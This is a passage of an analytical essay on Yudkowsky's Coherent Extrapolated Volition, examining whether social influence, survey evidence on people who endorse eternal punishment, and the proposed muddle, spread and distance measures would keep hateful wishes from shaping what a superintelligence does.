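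The participants had agreed to spend a weekend talking politics with opponents, which the follower might refuse to do. But the results suggest that the rules of a conversation can matter as much as the people in it. Someone has to write those rules and approve the briefing materials, which people from the opposing sides can check beforehand in a deliberative poll. A machine that extrapolates fifty years of conversation would have to decide how often quiet people speak and whether anyone interrupts a man who is whipping up a crowd.

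### Company for the other four

The father would probably benefit from living near the next village, and he might lose his habit of hating the villagers if they helped him dig a new well. More years with her sister could help or harm the ashamed hater, since the two might grow close or she might face fifty more years of comparisons between them.

The punisher already wants endless unbearable pain for the wicked, so like-minded friends can hardly make her want a harsher punishment. But they could persuade her that more people deserve it. A group that starts with murderers and torturers might add thieves and blasphemers, and then people who object to hell.

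In more varied company, she might befriend a man who spent twenty years in prison for killing someone. The contact experiments suggest that she would then want to spare him without feeling any differently about murderers in general. She could explain that he is sorry and the others aren't. If she met enough murderers, she could no longer treat each one as an exception. But growing up with humanity also means growing up with the families of murder victims, and some of them would give her new reasons to want murderers in hell.

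The result for a sadist depends heavily on when his growing up begins. If the machine starts again from his infancy with gentler parents, he may never become cruel, but the wishes would then be someone else's. If it starts from the man he is now, he brings his cruelty with him. Decades among kind people might soften him through habit, much as Hudson's small tasks softened students who hadn't wanted to change. Or he might learn to be charming and work out which friends would keep his secrets.

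In the extrapolation, the sadist's companions have to grow up with him too. He could torment some of them, and they might come to want him to suffer for it. Even a kind person might become cruel after fifty years with him. He could also meet other people who enjoy cruelty and be glad of their approval.

### Who decides which influences count

Yudkowsky accepts that not all company is good for people. He says humanity's extrapolated volition may judge some social influences "not worth extrapolating"; his example is not searching out the most appealing trash-talk TV. Elsewhere he adds that social influences are taken into account only "if we want them to be".

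So people themselves are supposed to judge, but the company they have kept has already shaped their judgment. Today's follower would keep the town's preachers and leave out the sect's, while a follower who had grown up among the sect would do the reverse. The machine could use his judgment after he has learned more and thought longer, but before he has grown up any farther. But then someone who had done his extra thinking alone would choose the company, and Yudkowsky included company because he didn't trust decisions made alone in a padded cell.

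Humanity could judge collectively if the machine combined people's wishes by following whatever most of their volitions agreed on, but this would give a majority power over how a minority grows up. Yudkowsky fears that a selfish 80 percent of humanity might ensure that the other 20 percent "also grew into selfish bastards".

Suppose a radio station in the follower's town calls the sect vermin every evening, and the machine leaves the broadcasts out of its extrapolation. If it does so because they are hateful, it is applying a filter. To be neutral, it would have to exclude them for a reason unrelated to the desires they encourage.

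The machine could object to the station's falsehoods, but knowing more would already have corrected those. It could object instead to the station's methods, which are fear, repetition and the announcer's fame, but many sermons use them too. A preacher can use fear and repetition to warn his congregation about hell, or to turn them against slavery by describing the slave market every Sunday. Yudkowsky names Martin Luther King as someone who loved everyone, and King moved people with rhythm, scripture and a minister's authority as well as with arguments. A rule against the station's methods would probably exclude some of the best influences people have had on one another.

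A stricter rule would admit only influences that work by giving people facts or good arguments. This would be close to neutral, but it would make the condition almost redundant, since knowing more and thinking faster already supply facts and arguments. That may be why growing up together is missing from the later version of the proposal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that "not every change is an improvement" and refuses to rely on what civilization would believe in a thousand years, because by then people might have accidentally blissed themselves out while editing their own brains. He looks for changes that come from new facts, more arguments or better self-understanding, whereas Huck's change of heart on the raft came from making a friend.

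The machine could also keep every influence, including the station and the sermons, in roughly its real-world proportion. Nobody would then be choosing influences for their content. But those proportions reflect who owns the transmitters, so a rich man who hates the sect would affect how the follower turns out more than the sect does.

### Whether the new want is still his

Suppose the machine chooses to extrapolate a life in which the follower lived among the sect, and that version of him wishes the sect well. The real follower has never lived among those people, so he could object that the machine would be acting on the wishes of someone he might have been rather than his own.

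One reply is that his actual wants came about in the same way. He hates the sect because he was born in that town, which he didn't choose either. If wants produced by company aren't his own, then neither is his hatred, nor are his language, his manners and most of his tastes. The reply works well against anyone who thinks that people's present wants are purely their own. But it treats every possible upbringing as equal, including one among people crueler than his neighbors, so it gives the machine no reason to prefer an upbringing among the sect to one in the town.

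The town also actually shaped the man who will have to live with whatever the machine does, while his childhood among the sect is hypothetical. He might accept fifty more years as a continuation of his life, since he expects to change as he gets older, but still reject a different childhood as a replacement for it.

The philosopher John Christman has suggested, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if he wouldn't object to how he acquired it once he saw the process clearly. The follower who grew up among the sect could look back on his friends and his marriage and not object. But the follower who stayed at home could look back on six people answering his question over dinner, and he may not object either.

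The machine might first ask the follower, as he is now, for his consent. He would happily agree to fifty more years among his friends but would probably refuse a week with the sect. If his answer is final, his hatred will determine the company he keeps, and that company will sustain the hatred. If the machine overrules him, somebody else has to choose his company, and the al-Qaeda programmers would choose devout Muslims as confidently as the atheist would choose skeptics.

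## How much endorsed cruelty would be left

Decades among kinder people might soften the punisher or the sadist, but none of the four conditions would reliably change them. How much this matters depends on how many such people there are. Nobody has extrapolated a person, so anyone estimating their number has to start from what people want now and guess how much of it would last.

### Counting the people who would build hell

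The best starting point is the six-country survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus, Clare Harris and their co-authors. Besides the statement about creating hell, respondents rated two others: that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and that they would create such a system if they could.

The researchers counted people who agreed as consistent endorsers only if they also chose "forever" from eleven options when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of all people deserve such pain forever. Someone clicking at random would give all three answers about 4 percent of the time.

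The researchers kept 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. They dropped those who failed an attention check, gave an impossible age or admitted to answering dishonestly. They also dropped anyone whose estimates of the share of humanity that deserves an extremely happy life and the share that deserves endless pain added up to more than 110 percent. This would catch anyone who dragged every slider to the right.

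Of those who remained, 11 to 14 percent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently endorsed creating hell, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures for the other two statements were slightly lower, at 7 to 11 percent in the first group of countries and 16 to 24 percent in the second. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so many of the Chinese endorsers presumably have no belief in God to lose.

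Pakistan's place in the lower group may be misleading. Only 13 percent of the people surveyed there passed the filter, and even they often contradicted themselves. About half agreed that we should create hell, a quarter agreed and also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent gave all three answers. The researchers suspect that some respondents saw hell as a deterrent, in which case they could want the threat of hell to exist without wanting anyone to end up there.

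### What the endorsers might want later

A hurried respondent may have read the question about hell as asking only whether evil people are bad. The researchers admit this, but they point out that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. That is a good reason to worry about an AI that obeys stated wishes, but CEV is supposed to disregard a hasty wish unless the person would still hold it after further thought.

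The survey can't show which wishes would survive, because it recorded what people thought on one day. Some endorsers may resemble the father and have the wrong people in mind. Others may be followers who would answer differently in another town. Some may disown the feeling behind their answer. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but he insists he would never want to act on it. A survey might count someone with Sapolsky's feelings as a punisher, while the machine would find that this person doesn't want to base any decision on those feelings.

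Believers might also change their answers if they thought more about their own religion. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell, and they expect most Christians and Muslims would call the idea blasphemous, because judgment belongs to God. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned cease to exist. But some believers have tried to make prophecies come true, and a person who thinks scripture requires a hell might see building one as an act of faith.

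The survey weakly suggests that more careful people want less punishment. When the researchers kept only the 748 respondents who were fluent in the survey's language, never exceeded 100 percent on the paired questions and wrote thoughtful comments, the results were similar but somewhat less retributive. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that thinking harder would change anyone's mind.

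Agreement with creating hell correlated less with sadism than with the view that society should enforce the respondent's core principles whether or not others agree, and even that correlation was modest (0.37). This suggests that a typical endorser is more like a zealot than like someone who enjoys cruelty, so how much endorsed cruelty would be left depends heavily on what zealots would want after reflection.

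### The case for optimism

Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* started a long debate about this in April 2026. He argues that people overestimate how cruel even a ruthless ruler is deep down, partly because they enjoy believing the worst of their enemies. He doesn't claim that all intelligent minds become good.

Habryka says much of a dictator's apparent cruelty is a way of staying in office. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer to do. Once a superintelligence had made him safe, he could stop. Habryka thinks such a ruler probably does love adoration, but he could be adored without making his admirers suffer.

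Hatred of particular people is harder to explain away. Habryka gives the example of a man who hates someone called Bob. The man could have Bob and thousands of other enemies tortured forever, but he would need very unusual beliefs to want trillions of copies of Bob made to torture. When a commenter described hatred as an urge that no amount of revenge can satisfy, Habryka replied that this sounded like "a dysfunctional loop" that few people would endorse on reflection.

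That leaves people who love torture for its own sake. Habryka accepts that they can exist and that his other arguments don't address them, but he thinks they are extremely rare. He put the chance that Putin is one at about 3 percent.

Even if Habryka is right about this, malice could survive extrapolation. By "not that bad" he means better than an empty universe, or one shaped by the values of an animal or an AI. In his example, Bob is still in agony at the end, but Habryka expects enough happiness elsewhere to outweigh it. One can agree that it would and still think the conditions failed to protect Bob.

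### Power as a pleasure

The commenter Thane Ruthenis objected that terrorizing people gives a different thrill from being adored by them. Some people also enjoy having a group it is acceptable to be cruel to. If they designed a world to suit themselves, they might include such a group specifically to make it suffer.

This objection weakens another of Habryka's arguments. He notes that the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mindless mass of muscle and fat, and suggests that a perfect servant or admirer might also lack the capacity to suffer. The argument may work when suffering is a by-product, as it is for a robber or a factory farmer, but a malicious person would regard a victim who couldn't suffer as a fake.

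Another commenter suggested that a sadist really wants the feeling of power and would stop being cruel if he no longer enjoyed it. Cruelty would then be more like watching films, which people stop doing when they don't enjoy it, than like looking after children, which parents keep doing even on days when they hate it. If so, the machine could supply the thrill without a victim. Habryka was unconvinced, because one could redescribe almost any desire as a desire for the feeling of satisfying it.

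Still, the suggestion offers a useful test. Suppose the machine offers a cruel man a perfect illusion of a victim and tells him that nobody is there. If he is content with that, he wanted the thrill, and the stranger is safe. The sadist would refuse because he wants a real person to suffer, and the punisher would refuse because an illusion would leave the murderers unpunished.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether security makes rulers kinder. The commenter Kaj Sotala pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal after nobody could restrain them. Habryka could reply that they never felt safe. Another commenter looked at hereditary rulers who had led fairly sheltered lives and judged that about half turned out well, while the rest let the nobles around them neglect everyone else. That judgment was an informal impression of a few cases, and neglect is a different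 failing from malice.

### Hatred that protects itself

Sotala agreed that some people would gladly give up a hatred once they saw how it controlled them. But he also described another kind of hater, one who hates Bob and wants him to suffer above all else. Such a person would realize that giving up the hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and so would steer their own reflection to keep it.

This man couldn't keep the facts out of his extrapolation by refusing to hear them. But the extrapolation would also depend on who he wished he were and how he wished to be extrapolated, and he could wish to be a man who never forgave Bob. The conditions that would free the ashamed hater of his hatred would therefore also let this man keep his.

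Althaus and his co-authors make a similar argument about fanatics, whom they define as people with absolute certainty, total hatred of an enemy group and a readiness to use any violence. They think fanatics often want, above all, to have their beliefs confirmed. Someone who believes he has received the word of God may see nothing to improve in it, and may wish to become more devout and unwavering. When the facts contradict his beliefs, he may try to change the facts. They cite Yigal Amir, who murdered the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

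They also imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains control of a superintelligence in 2040 after a career of torture and executions. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They ask whether a machine that cared about him would put him through that, or would spare him by making the world fit his beliefs. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the machine predicts what the leader would want if he knew the truth, so the prediction has to include the discovery, but the real leader wouldn't have to suffer it. If he could choose how the machine extrapolated him, though, he might ask it to leave the discovery out, and the formula isn't clear about whether the machine should agree.

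The researchers suggest that some fanatics might accept a fair process of learning if told that more knowledge could only prove them right. Yudkowsky's hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers accept extrapolation for much the same reason. The researchers doubt that real fanatics would be so careful, because a group could steal the technology without acquiring the humility that Yudkowsky thinks building it would require.

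Many people besides fanatics put other things ahead of evidence. In one study the researchers cite, about 20 percent of people in Western countries leaned against the idea that beliefs should respond to evidence. In another survey, 30 percent of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. In Pakistan, over 90 percent said religion is always right in such conflicts. These attitudes would probably make people resist correction in ordinary life, but they are weaker evidence of what the same people would want after the machine had worked out the consequences of the correction.

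The researchers estimate that between 500 million and a billion people could count as fanatics, using support for political or religious violence as their main measure. Habryka objected that hardly any of those people defend a belief at all costs. In his view, most are extreme because the people around them are, and they mellow when their surroundings change.

He is right that a survey answer about violence doesn't show a person is beyond persuasion, and the researchers say many fanatics can reform. But his reply helps the proposal only if the extrapolation changes people's surroundings. If the machine has a zealot mature further among other zealots, the zealot might never meet the opposition that would have mellowed him. Sotala made nearly the same point about real life, where a movement can keep its members among the same people for a very long time.

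### People who would never think about it

Zach Stein-Perlman, also commenting on Habryka's post, thought it likely that Putin would never reflect on anything important, even with a superintelligence at his command. He said that people dislike changing their minds and that Putin might ignore advice that made him look bad. Habryka answered that a competent man who hoped to live for centuries would surely choose to become smarter at some point. Another commenter replied that such a man could become smarter without reconsidering his values.

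Part of this worry doesn't apply to CEV, because the machine predicts what people would conclude after a year of thought, whether or not they would ever do that thinking. Habryka agreed that if Putin simply took power, the most likely outcome would be "much dumber" than carrying out Putin's extrapolated wishes.

A person can think for a year without thinking about values. A bully given more intelligence may use it to play chess, make money or think up better insults. Under Yudkowsky's later wording, people consider all the arguments, so the bully would at least encounter the ones against bullying, but they might not interest him. In that case he would finish the process much the same as before, having neither approved of his cruelty nor rejected it.

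A person could also decide in advance not to let their values change. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka posted in May 2026, describes a hypothetical in which Hitler gains perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he is embarrassed to discover that he blamed the Jews for things they didn't cause. If the self-control comes first, he worries that learning might change his values, so he fixes his ideals in place before learning anything.

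One commenter objected that Hitler would have no reason to fix his hatred of Jews in place if he hated them only because of what he thought they had done. The objection works for someone who sees his hatred as a means, but not for someone who values the hatred itself or for a believer who dreads losing his faith more than being wrong.

Kind people might want similar protection. A commenter who disliked permanent locks said he would still want a safeguard, perhaps one that reset his mind and let him think again, in case his future self filled the universe with torture chambers. The machine would protect both the commenter's decency and the zealot's hatred if it allowed such safeguards, and would leave both open to change if it forbade them.

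### Three numbers that people confuse

The May reply's guess is that 5 to 50 percent of people would go on hurting others even once they had godlike knowledge and felt completely secure. Other people in the debate gave much lower figures, but they were often estimating something else.

| Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 7–25% | Survey respondents who consistently endorse endless punishment now |
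| About 1% | People with more sadism than empathy when under no pressure |
| 5–50% | People who would still hurt others when wise and secure |
| Under 5% | People who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection |
| About 3% | The chance that one particular ruler loves torture for its own sake |

Only the first row comes from data. The others are guesses from Habryka, the May reply and its comments. They also mix up three separate claims: how many people are malicious today, how many would stay malicious after extrapolation, and how much harm each of them would want. Someone could believe that half of humanity is malicious now, that nearly all of them would lose their malice after extrapolation, and that the few who didn't would each want one old enemy to live miserably.

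The number of malicious people depends heavily on the definition. Most people's ideas about punishment are at least partly retributive, so most people would count as malicious if the definition included wanting any wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake. A commenter on the May reply objected to calling people monsters for valuing justice. Its author answered that hurting people in proportion to the hurt they caused seemed fair, but torturing someone forever for unbelief did not, and acknowledged a gray area in between. Survey respondents were asked about unbearable pain that never ends, which avoids most of that gray area.

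A better count would use representative samples. On one U.S. recruitment site the researchers used, 39 percent of respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on another, which was much closer to the national figure. Researchers could also ask people who endorse the punishment whether they would still want it if it deterred nobody and no one ever heard of it. To count sadists, they could test whether people would give something up to hurt someone, much as economists do when they test for spite.

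Habryka finds the existing research on people without empathy disappointing. He argues that because human traits vary along a spectrum, someone with no concern for anyone is unlikely to exist. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that the spectrum of caring runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in others' pain, so the existence of a spectrum doesn't rule out people at the far end. Others cited criminal cases in which people who had blackmailed children online told one another how much they enjoyed it.

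### How many would stay malicious

The second claim matters most for CEV and has the least evidence. Althaus and his co-authors think that many people with cruel personalities know it and would rather be different, whereas fanatics are more likely to approve of their own wish to harm. The claim about cruel personalities fits poorly with Hudson's results, in which most students who scored high on psychopathy had no wish to become less psychopathic.

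Suppose that 10 percent of adults want endless punishment now. If one in a hundred of them would still want it after extrapolation, that is one adult in a thousand. If 20 percent want it now and a quarter of them would still want it, that is one in twenty. The survey gives some support to the starting figures, but the shares who would keep the wish are invented. Still, even one in a thousand would be several million people worldwide, and the four conditions would have to work remarkably well to get the number much lower. Sadists would add to that number, and even if they are very rare, a larger share of them would probably remain sadistic.

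Better evidence would come from following the same people over time. Researchers could find consistent endorsers of hell, give them months to consider arguments on both sides, let them meet former prisoners and victims' families, and then ask the questions again. They could also ask the endorsers at the start whether they hoped to change. Studies of people who have left violent movements would help too, especially if they distinguished those who had changed their minds from those who had only lost their comrades. If most endorsers gave up the wish within months, that would be encouraging, unless the researchers had simply worn them down. If they kept it, a longer and better process might still change them.

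Habryka suggested a simpler survey of whether people would, on reflection, want to keep believing false things. It would test his hope that zealots prefer the truth, but it wouldn't show what the punisher wants, because she already knows the truth about the murderers.

### How much harm each would want

A man who wants revenge on his former business partner wants one person to suffer, but the survey's endorsers want much more. Anyone who says that 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever is talking about roughly 80 million people. More than half of all the respondents who passed the filter gave a figure at least that high, and a quarter said 7 percent or more. Many of them weren't consistent endorsers, though. People are also bad at picturing a small percentage of humanity, so some might choose a much lower figure if they saw it as a list of names.

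A commenter on the May reply thought much of the disagreement was explained by the difference between wanting revenge on particular enemies and wanting suffering that grows with the population. The commenter could just about imagine 5 percent or more of people wanting the first, but expected far fewer to want the second. Habryka relies on the same distinction when he says that a hater would be satisfied with one Bob.

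Sotala's obsessive hater might not be satisfied even after inflicting as much pain on Bob as Bob could feel. He would still be furious, and making more Bobs might be the only way left to hurt him further. Another commenter thought that people who love torture might explore new forms of it as eagerly as others explore art, and want their friends to join in. A critic noted that Habryka expects even a selfish ruler to fill the universe with happy people but doubts that a cruel one would fill it with victims, and asked why only the good wish would grow to that scale.

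Althaus and his co-authors expect fanatics to want more harm than sadists do. They describe most cruel people as self-centered and opportunistic, and so perhaps easily persuaded to give up cruelty for something else they want. A fanatic who thinks justice requires punishment everywhere has no obvious stopping point. The punisher is somewhere between the two. The number of murderers is limited, and she doesn't want to create more, but she sets no limit on how long they should suffer.

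Researchers could learn more about this by asking people who want others to suffer whether one victim would be enough, whether they would want new victims once every existing wrongdoer had been punished, and what they would accept instead. The last question matters because someone who would accept a house by the sea in place of revenge is much less dangerous than someone who would give up that house to make an enemy suffer for another year.

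## Muddle, spread and distance: how a surviving hateful want is weighed

If a hateful want survives all four conditions, the machine still has to decide how much it counts. Yudkowsky proposed weighing it by its muddle, spread and distance. None of these measures depends on what the want is for, so the machine can apply them to a wish for hell in the same way as to a wish for a banana.

Yudkowsky called muddle, spread and distance "ad hoc" measures, gave no formula for them, and expected to replace them with something more elegant. He doesn't use them on Arbital. But any procedure that weighs wishes, rather than just counting the people who hold them, will need something similar.

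### The banana, three ways

Yudkowsky's example of muddle, or self-contradiction, is that you wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if you got one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't. The machine can't please you whether or not it gives you the banana.

Spread is unpredictability in what you will want. There is spread if you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on random events, on facts nobody knows or on a calculation too long to carry out, but none if your wanting or not wanting one is predictable. You could have a great deal of spread and still be perfectly clear about what you want once tomorrow comes.

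Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground zero". A volition's distance from it depends on how hard the volition would be to explain to the present person, and on how firm the steps leading to it are. At short distance, the person would readily agree once he heard it explained, as most people would if shown an easier way to reach a banana. At medium distance, he would need a long education and a lot of argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find the volition "blankly incomprehensible".

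### Conflicted haters and conflicted protectors

The ashamed hater's want is muddled in the same way as the want for the banana, because she would be disgusted with herself if her sister were ruined, yet she resents it when her sister does well. Becoming the person she wishes she were should remove the want completely, so muddle matters in her case mainly if the machine extrapolates her only a little way. Muddle would also reduce the weight of the father's want for revenge if he still hates the villagers out of habit while knowing they did nothing.

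The sadist has no such conflict, because he wants the stranger to suffer and approves of wanting it. The punisher is conflicted if she winces at the thought of the screams. But if she is ashamed of wincing, the machine will remove the wince and her muddle with it. Extrapolation tends to settle inner conflicts, so any malice that survives it will probably be less muddled than before and count for more.

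A psychological theory also predicts little muddle in fanatics. *Significance loss brings to extreme self-care related behaviors* explains that people normally pursue several needs at once, which keeps them from harming themselves or others for the sake of any one. Extremism begins when a single need overwhelms the rest and those constraints disappear. Someone in that state has few other wants left to conflict with his hatred.

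People who protect others are often more conflicted. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a psychologist describes people who try to be tolerant as torn between disliking a view and respecting the other person's right to hold it. For an intolerant person, opposing a view and lashing out at its holder are "perfectly in sync". A townsman who detests the sect but thinks its members have a right to worship would therefore be more muddled than the follower, and his wish to protect them would count for less.

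Tolerance may also have more spread. In a 1996 survey, the political scientist Gibson asked Russians whether they would allow their political enemies civil liberties, then gave them arguments against their answers. He found that tolerance was "more pliable than intolerance".

These findings are about tolerating people one dislikes. Someone who is fond of the sect's members has no such conflict, and most people who oppose torture chambers don't have mixed feelings about them. The muddle discount would apply mainly to reluctant protectors, such as a man who wants to spare a murderer from endless pain but half hopes the murderer suffers it. Such people may be common, since most people's ideas about punishment are partly retributive.

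Conflicted people may still do harm. *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions* (Siev and Petty, 2024) reports six studies with 13,055 participants. People who felt conflicted about their political views were less inclined to vote but more willing to support extreme actions, including violence, although the effect was small in national surveys. Siev and Petty suggest that inner conflict is uncomfortable, and that extreme acts let people appear surer than they are.

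This partly helps the proposal, because discounting muddled volitions might reduce the weight of some violent wishes. But these people felt conflicted about issues such as abortion or gun control, not necessarily about hitting an opponent. Yudkowsky asks only that volitions be unmuddled "in the domain of agreement", so the machine would have to decide whether mixed feelings about abortion count against a wish to hurt people over it.

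### People who could turn out either way

Measuring spread avoids some of the problems with the earlier conditions. The machine had no neutral way to choose between the follower's two lives, one in his town and one among the sect. If it measures spread, it can work out both lives, find that they lead to opposite wishes, and give little weight to either wish. It could treat the punisher the same way if her view of hell depended on which arguments she read first. This seems to me the best use of the three measures, because it discounts some hatred without anyone having to judge that hatred is bad.

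However, the amount of spread depends on which lives the machine considers, and someone has to decide how wide that range should be. If it considers only those that continue from the follower's present home, he may hate the sect in all of them, which would leave almost no spread. If it includes every childhood he might have had, his spread will be large, but so will everyone else's. Even a woman who has never wanted to hurt anybody would have been cruel after some upbringings, so her kindness would lose weight too.

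Yudkowsky points out that the wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. You might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. If you don't know what kind of person you want to be, though, that uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions. A young man may admire both his forgiving grandmother and his vengeful uncle. Until he chooses between them, his wishes about his enemies have a lot of spread and count for little, but if he settles on the uncle, his desire for revenge will count almost in full.

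Klein and Stavrova (2023), in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, found that on most issues, people who began with extreme attitudes changed more than moderates did and tended to move towards the middle. They analyzed surveys that had questioned 4,668 Americans up to three times, at two-year intervals, and 11,570 Dutch people over as many as 13 years. It would be worrying if extreme people changed less than moderates, because they would then have less spread.

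Some of this movement could be an illusion, since anyone who ticks an extreme answer by mistake will probably look more moderate the next time. But related attitudes changed together while unrelated ones didn't, and random mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern. In a separate experiment with 283 people, participants expected extremists to be the more stubborn group.

Short-term studies can give different results. ISSEP's *Facts Won't Save Us* describes research from 2025 in which people with more extreme views, on the left or the right, were more resistant to changing their beliefs when they saw counterevidence. Both results could be correct, since Klein and Stavrova suggest that extremists may resist change over weeks but not over years. That would favor a machine that extrapolates people a long way.

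But the extremists in these surveys were mostly the top and bottom tenth of ordinary respondents, on subjects such as income redistribution and smacking children. Extreme views were steadier than moderate ones on gay rights in America and on euthanasia in the Netherlands. Many people see those as questions of basic right and wrong, which is also how the punisher sees hell. I don't put much weight on two exceptions, especially since attitudes to infidelity didn't follow the same pattern, but they are a reason not to assume her view would soften.

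### How far to extrapolate

If the machine acted only on short-distance volitions, it would help the ashamed hater, who would take a pill for her envy tonight. It might not help the father, who throws out anyone who mentions latrines and so doesn't readily accept even a simple correction. The follower would need a long argument before he gave up his hatred. The machine would carry out Fred's plan to kill Steve, because Yudkowsky places Fred's eventual rejection of the plan at medium distance.

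With no limit on distance, the machine might extrapolate people into selves that nobody alive today could recognize. Yudkowsky says that following someone's wish to be better far enough may lead to a "Power", a being too alien for the present person to comprehend. Such a being might have outgrown hatred, or it might want something terrible for reasons we couldn't understand. A limit would protect murderers from the far sterner person the punisher might become, but it would also stop the extrapolation of other people before they had time to become kinder.

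Yudkowsky mostly relies on medium distance. His hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers would advise going that far "even against the force of muddled short-distance opposition". He thinks both he and they would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to trust long-distance volitions.

He would also let the machine adjust the distance until people's wishes agreed. But people might agree on something vindictive after three years of reflection and on something gentler after thirty. The machine looks only for agreement, so it would stop at three years unless people's more distant selves vetoed the result.

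The distance to a change of heart also isn't fixed. A machine that explained things better would shorten it, and living among people who had already given up the same hatred might too. So the follower's kinder self could count for less simply because nobody in his town has ever given up that hatred.

### "Do this" and "don't do that"

Yudkowsky wants requests to lose weight faster than warnings as muddle, spread and distance increase, so the machine should be slow to accept a "yes" and should "listen carefully for 'no'". Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

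This rule works against most malice. The sadist and the punisher want the machine to bring about something specific, which takes more agreement than preventing it. The rule also helps people who would outgrow their hatred, because a distant self can stop a murder without proposing anything. Yudkowsky says a person's immediate decision counts for something, but a future self who would "predictably shriek in horror" may outweigh it, even though that self is more distant.

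However, the rule may not apply when it is most needed. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement and influence could make the first version of the system too hard to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to remove the need for compromise. He reclassified the rules as features of a good place to live, to be included in the starting procedure only if they didn't get in the way of improving it. So a large enough majority might be able to rewrite the whole system without overcoming a bias towards "no".

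### Hatred phrased as a prohibition

The punisher could ask the machine never to let murderers be at peace, instead of asking it to make them suffer forever. The follower's town could say of the sect, "Do not let them live freely." If the machine went by the wording, these wishes would get the easier treatment meant for warnings. It works from people's minds rather than their sentences, so rewording a wish shouldn't by itself change how it is treated, but the machine still needs a way to tell a warning from a demand.

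Yudkowsky says that preventing something takes less consensus when it rules out only a narrow slice of possible futures. Hardly any of the futures we would otherwise expect contain a man-made hell, so a ban on building one rules out very little. The sect's members live freely in most futures, so a ban on their living freely rules out a great deal and should need much wider agreement.

The town could get around this by asking for many small bans. It could ask the machine to stop the sect's members from teaching, then from owning a radio station, then from meeting after dark. Each ban is narrow, but together they amount to the original one. The machine could add them up, but it would need a way to measure how large each one is. If the sect has only forty members, imprisoning them would change almost nothing for anyone else. The machine would have to count how much the change matters to those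 forty people to judge it large, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether it should.

The hardest case is a demand that the machine do nothing. Suppose it could cure a disease that is killing the sect's members, but the town wants it not to. The town's wish is purely a "don't". The dying people's plea for a cure is strong and clear, but it is a "do", so it may need more support than the demand to let them die. Yudkowsky hopes the machine would give humanity "emergency first aid", but a hateful veto could deny it to some people.

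Letting people veto only what happens to themselves would stop the town from blocking the cure, but it would also stop people from blocking a stranger's torture.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how the measures might combine. The formula below is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's, and all the numbers are invented.

weight = strength × (1 − muddle) × (1 − spread) × distance factor

Strength, muddle and spread each run from 0 to 1. The distance factor starts at 1, and each step of extrapolation multiplies it by 0.5 if the want is a "do" and by 0.9 if it is a "don't". After three steps, a "do" keeps about 13 percent of its force and a "don't" keeps about 73 percent.

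The punisher's desire for murderers to go to hell has a strength of 0.9. Her muddle and spread are both 0.05, and she already wants this today, so the distance is zero steps. Her want therefore weighs 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

Her opponent is mildly against building hell, with a strength of 0.4. He half thinks that murderers deserve it (muddle 0.4), could still change his mind (spread 0.3), and needs one step of reflection to reach his objection. His "don't" weighs 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.15, less than a fifth as much as her "do".

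The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Want | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher's "do" | None | 0.81 |
| | Strength falls to 0.45 | 0.41 |
| | Muddle rises to 0.5 | 0.43 |
| | Spread rises to 0.5 | 0.43 |
| | One step away | 0.41 |
| | Three steps away | 0.10 |
| Opponent's "don't" | None | 0.15 |
| | Strength rises to 0.9 | 0.34 |
| | Muddle falls to 0.05 | 0.24 |
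| | Spread falls to 0.05 | 0.21 |
| | No steps needed | 0.17 |

No single change brings the opponent's weight close to the punisher's. For muddle alone to bring her weight down to his, her muddle would have to rise to about 0.82. The opponent weighs less because the formula counts his doubts against him several times. It gives punishers no advantage, since an opponent who felt as strongly and as surely as she does would also weigh 0.81.

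The formula gives the wish of the punisher who winces a weight of 0.43 today, when her muddle is 0.5. If the machine takes her one step further, to the stern self she admires, her muddle falls back to 0.05. The step also halves the weight of a "do", so her wish for hell then weighs 0.41, about the same as before. But if the machine counts her wish as a "don't", because she wants no murderer ever to be at peace, it weighs 0.73, so losing her pity would have made her wish count for much more.

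The formula weakens the punisher's want less than Yudkowsky intended, because he wanted muddle and spread, as well as distance, to weaken a "do" faster than a "don't". Squaring the muddle and spread terms for every "do" could allow for this, but it would lower her original weight only from 0.81 to 0.73, because her muddle and spread are both low.

### The advantage of being certain

The measures are neutral in that they don't depend on what people want. The al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist could both accept them, since each side presumably thinks its own wishes are clear and settled. But the measures favor certainty, which fanatics have almost by definition.

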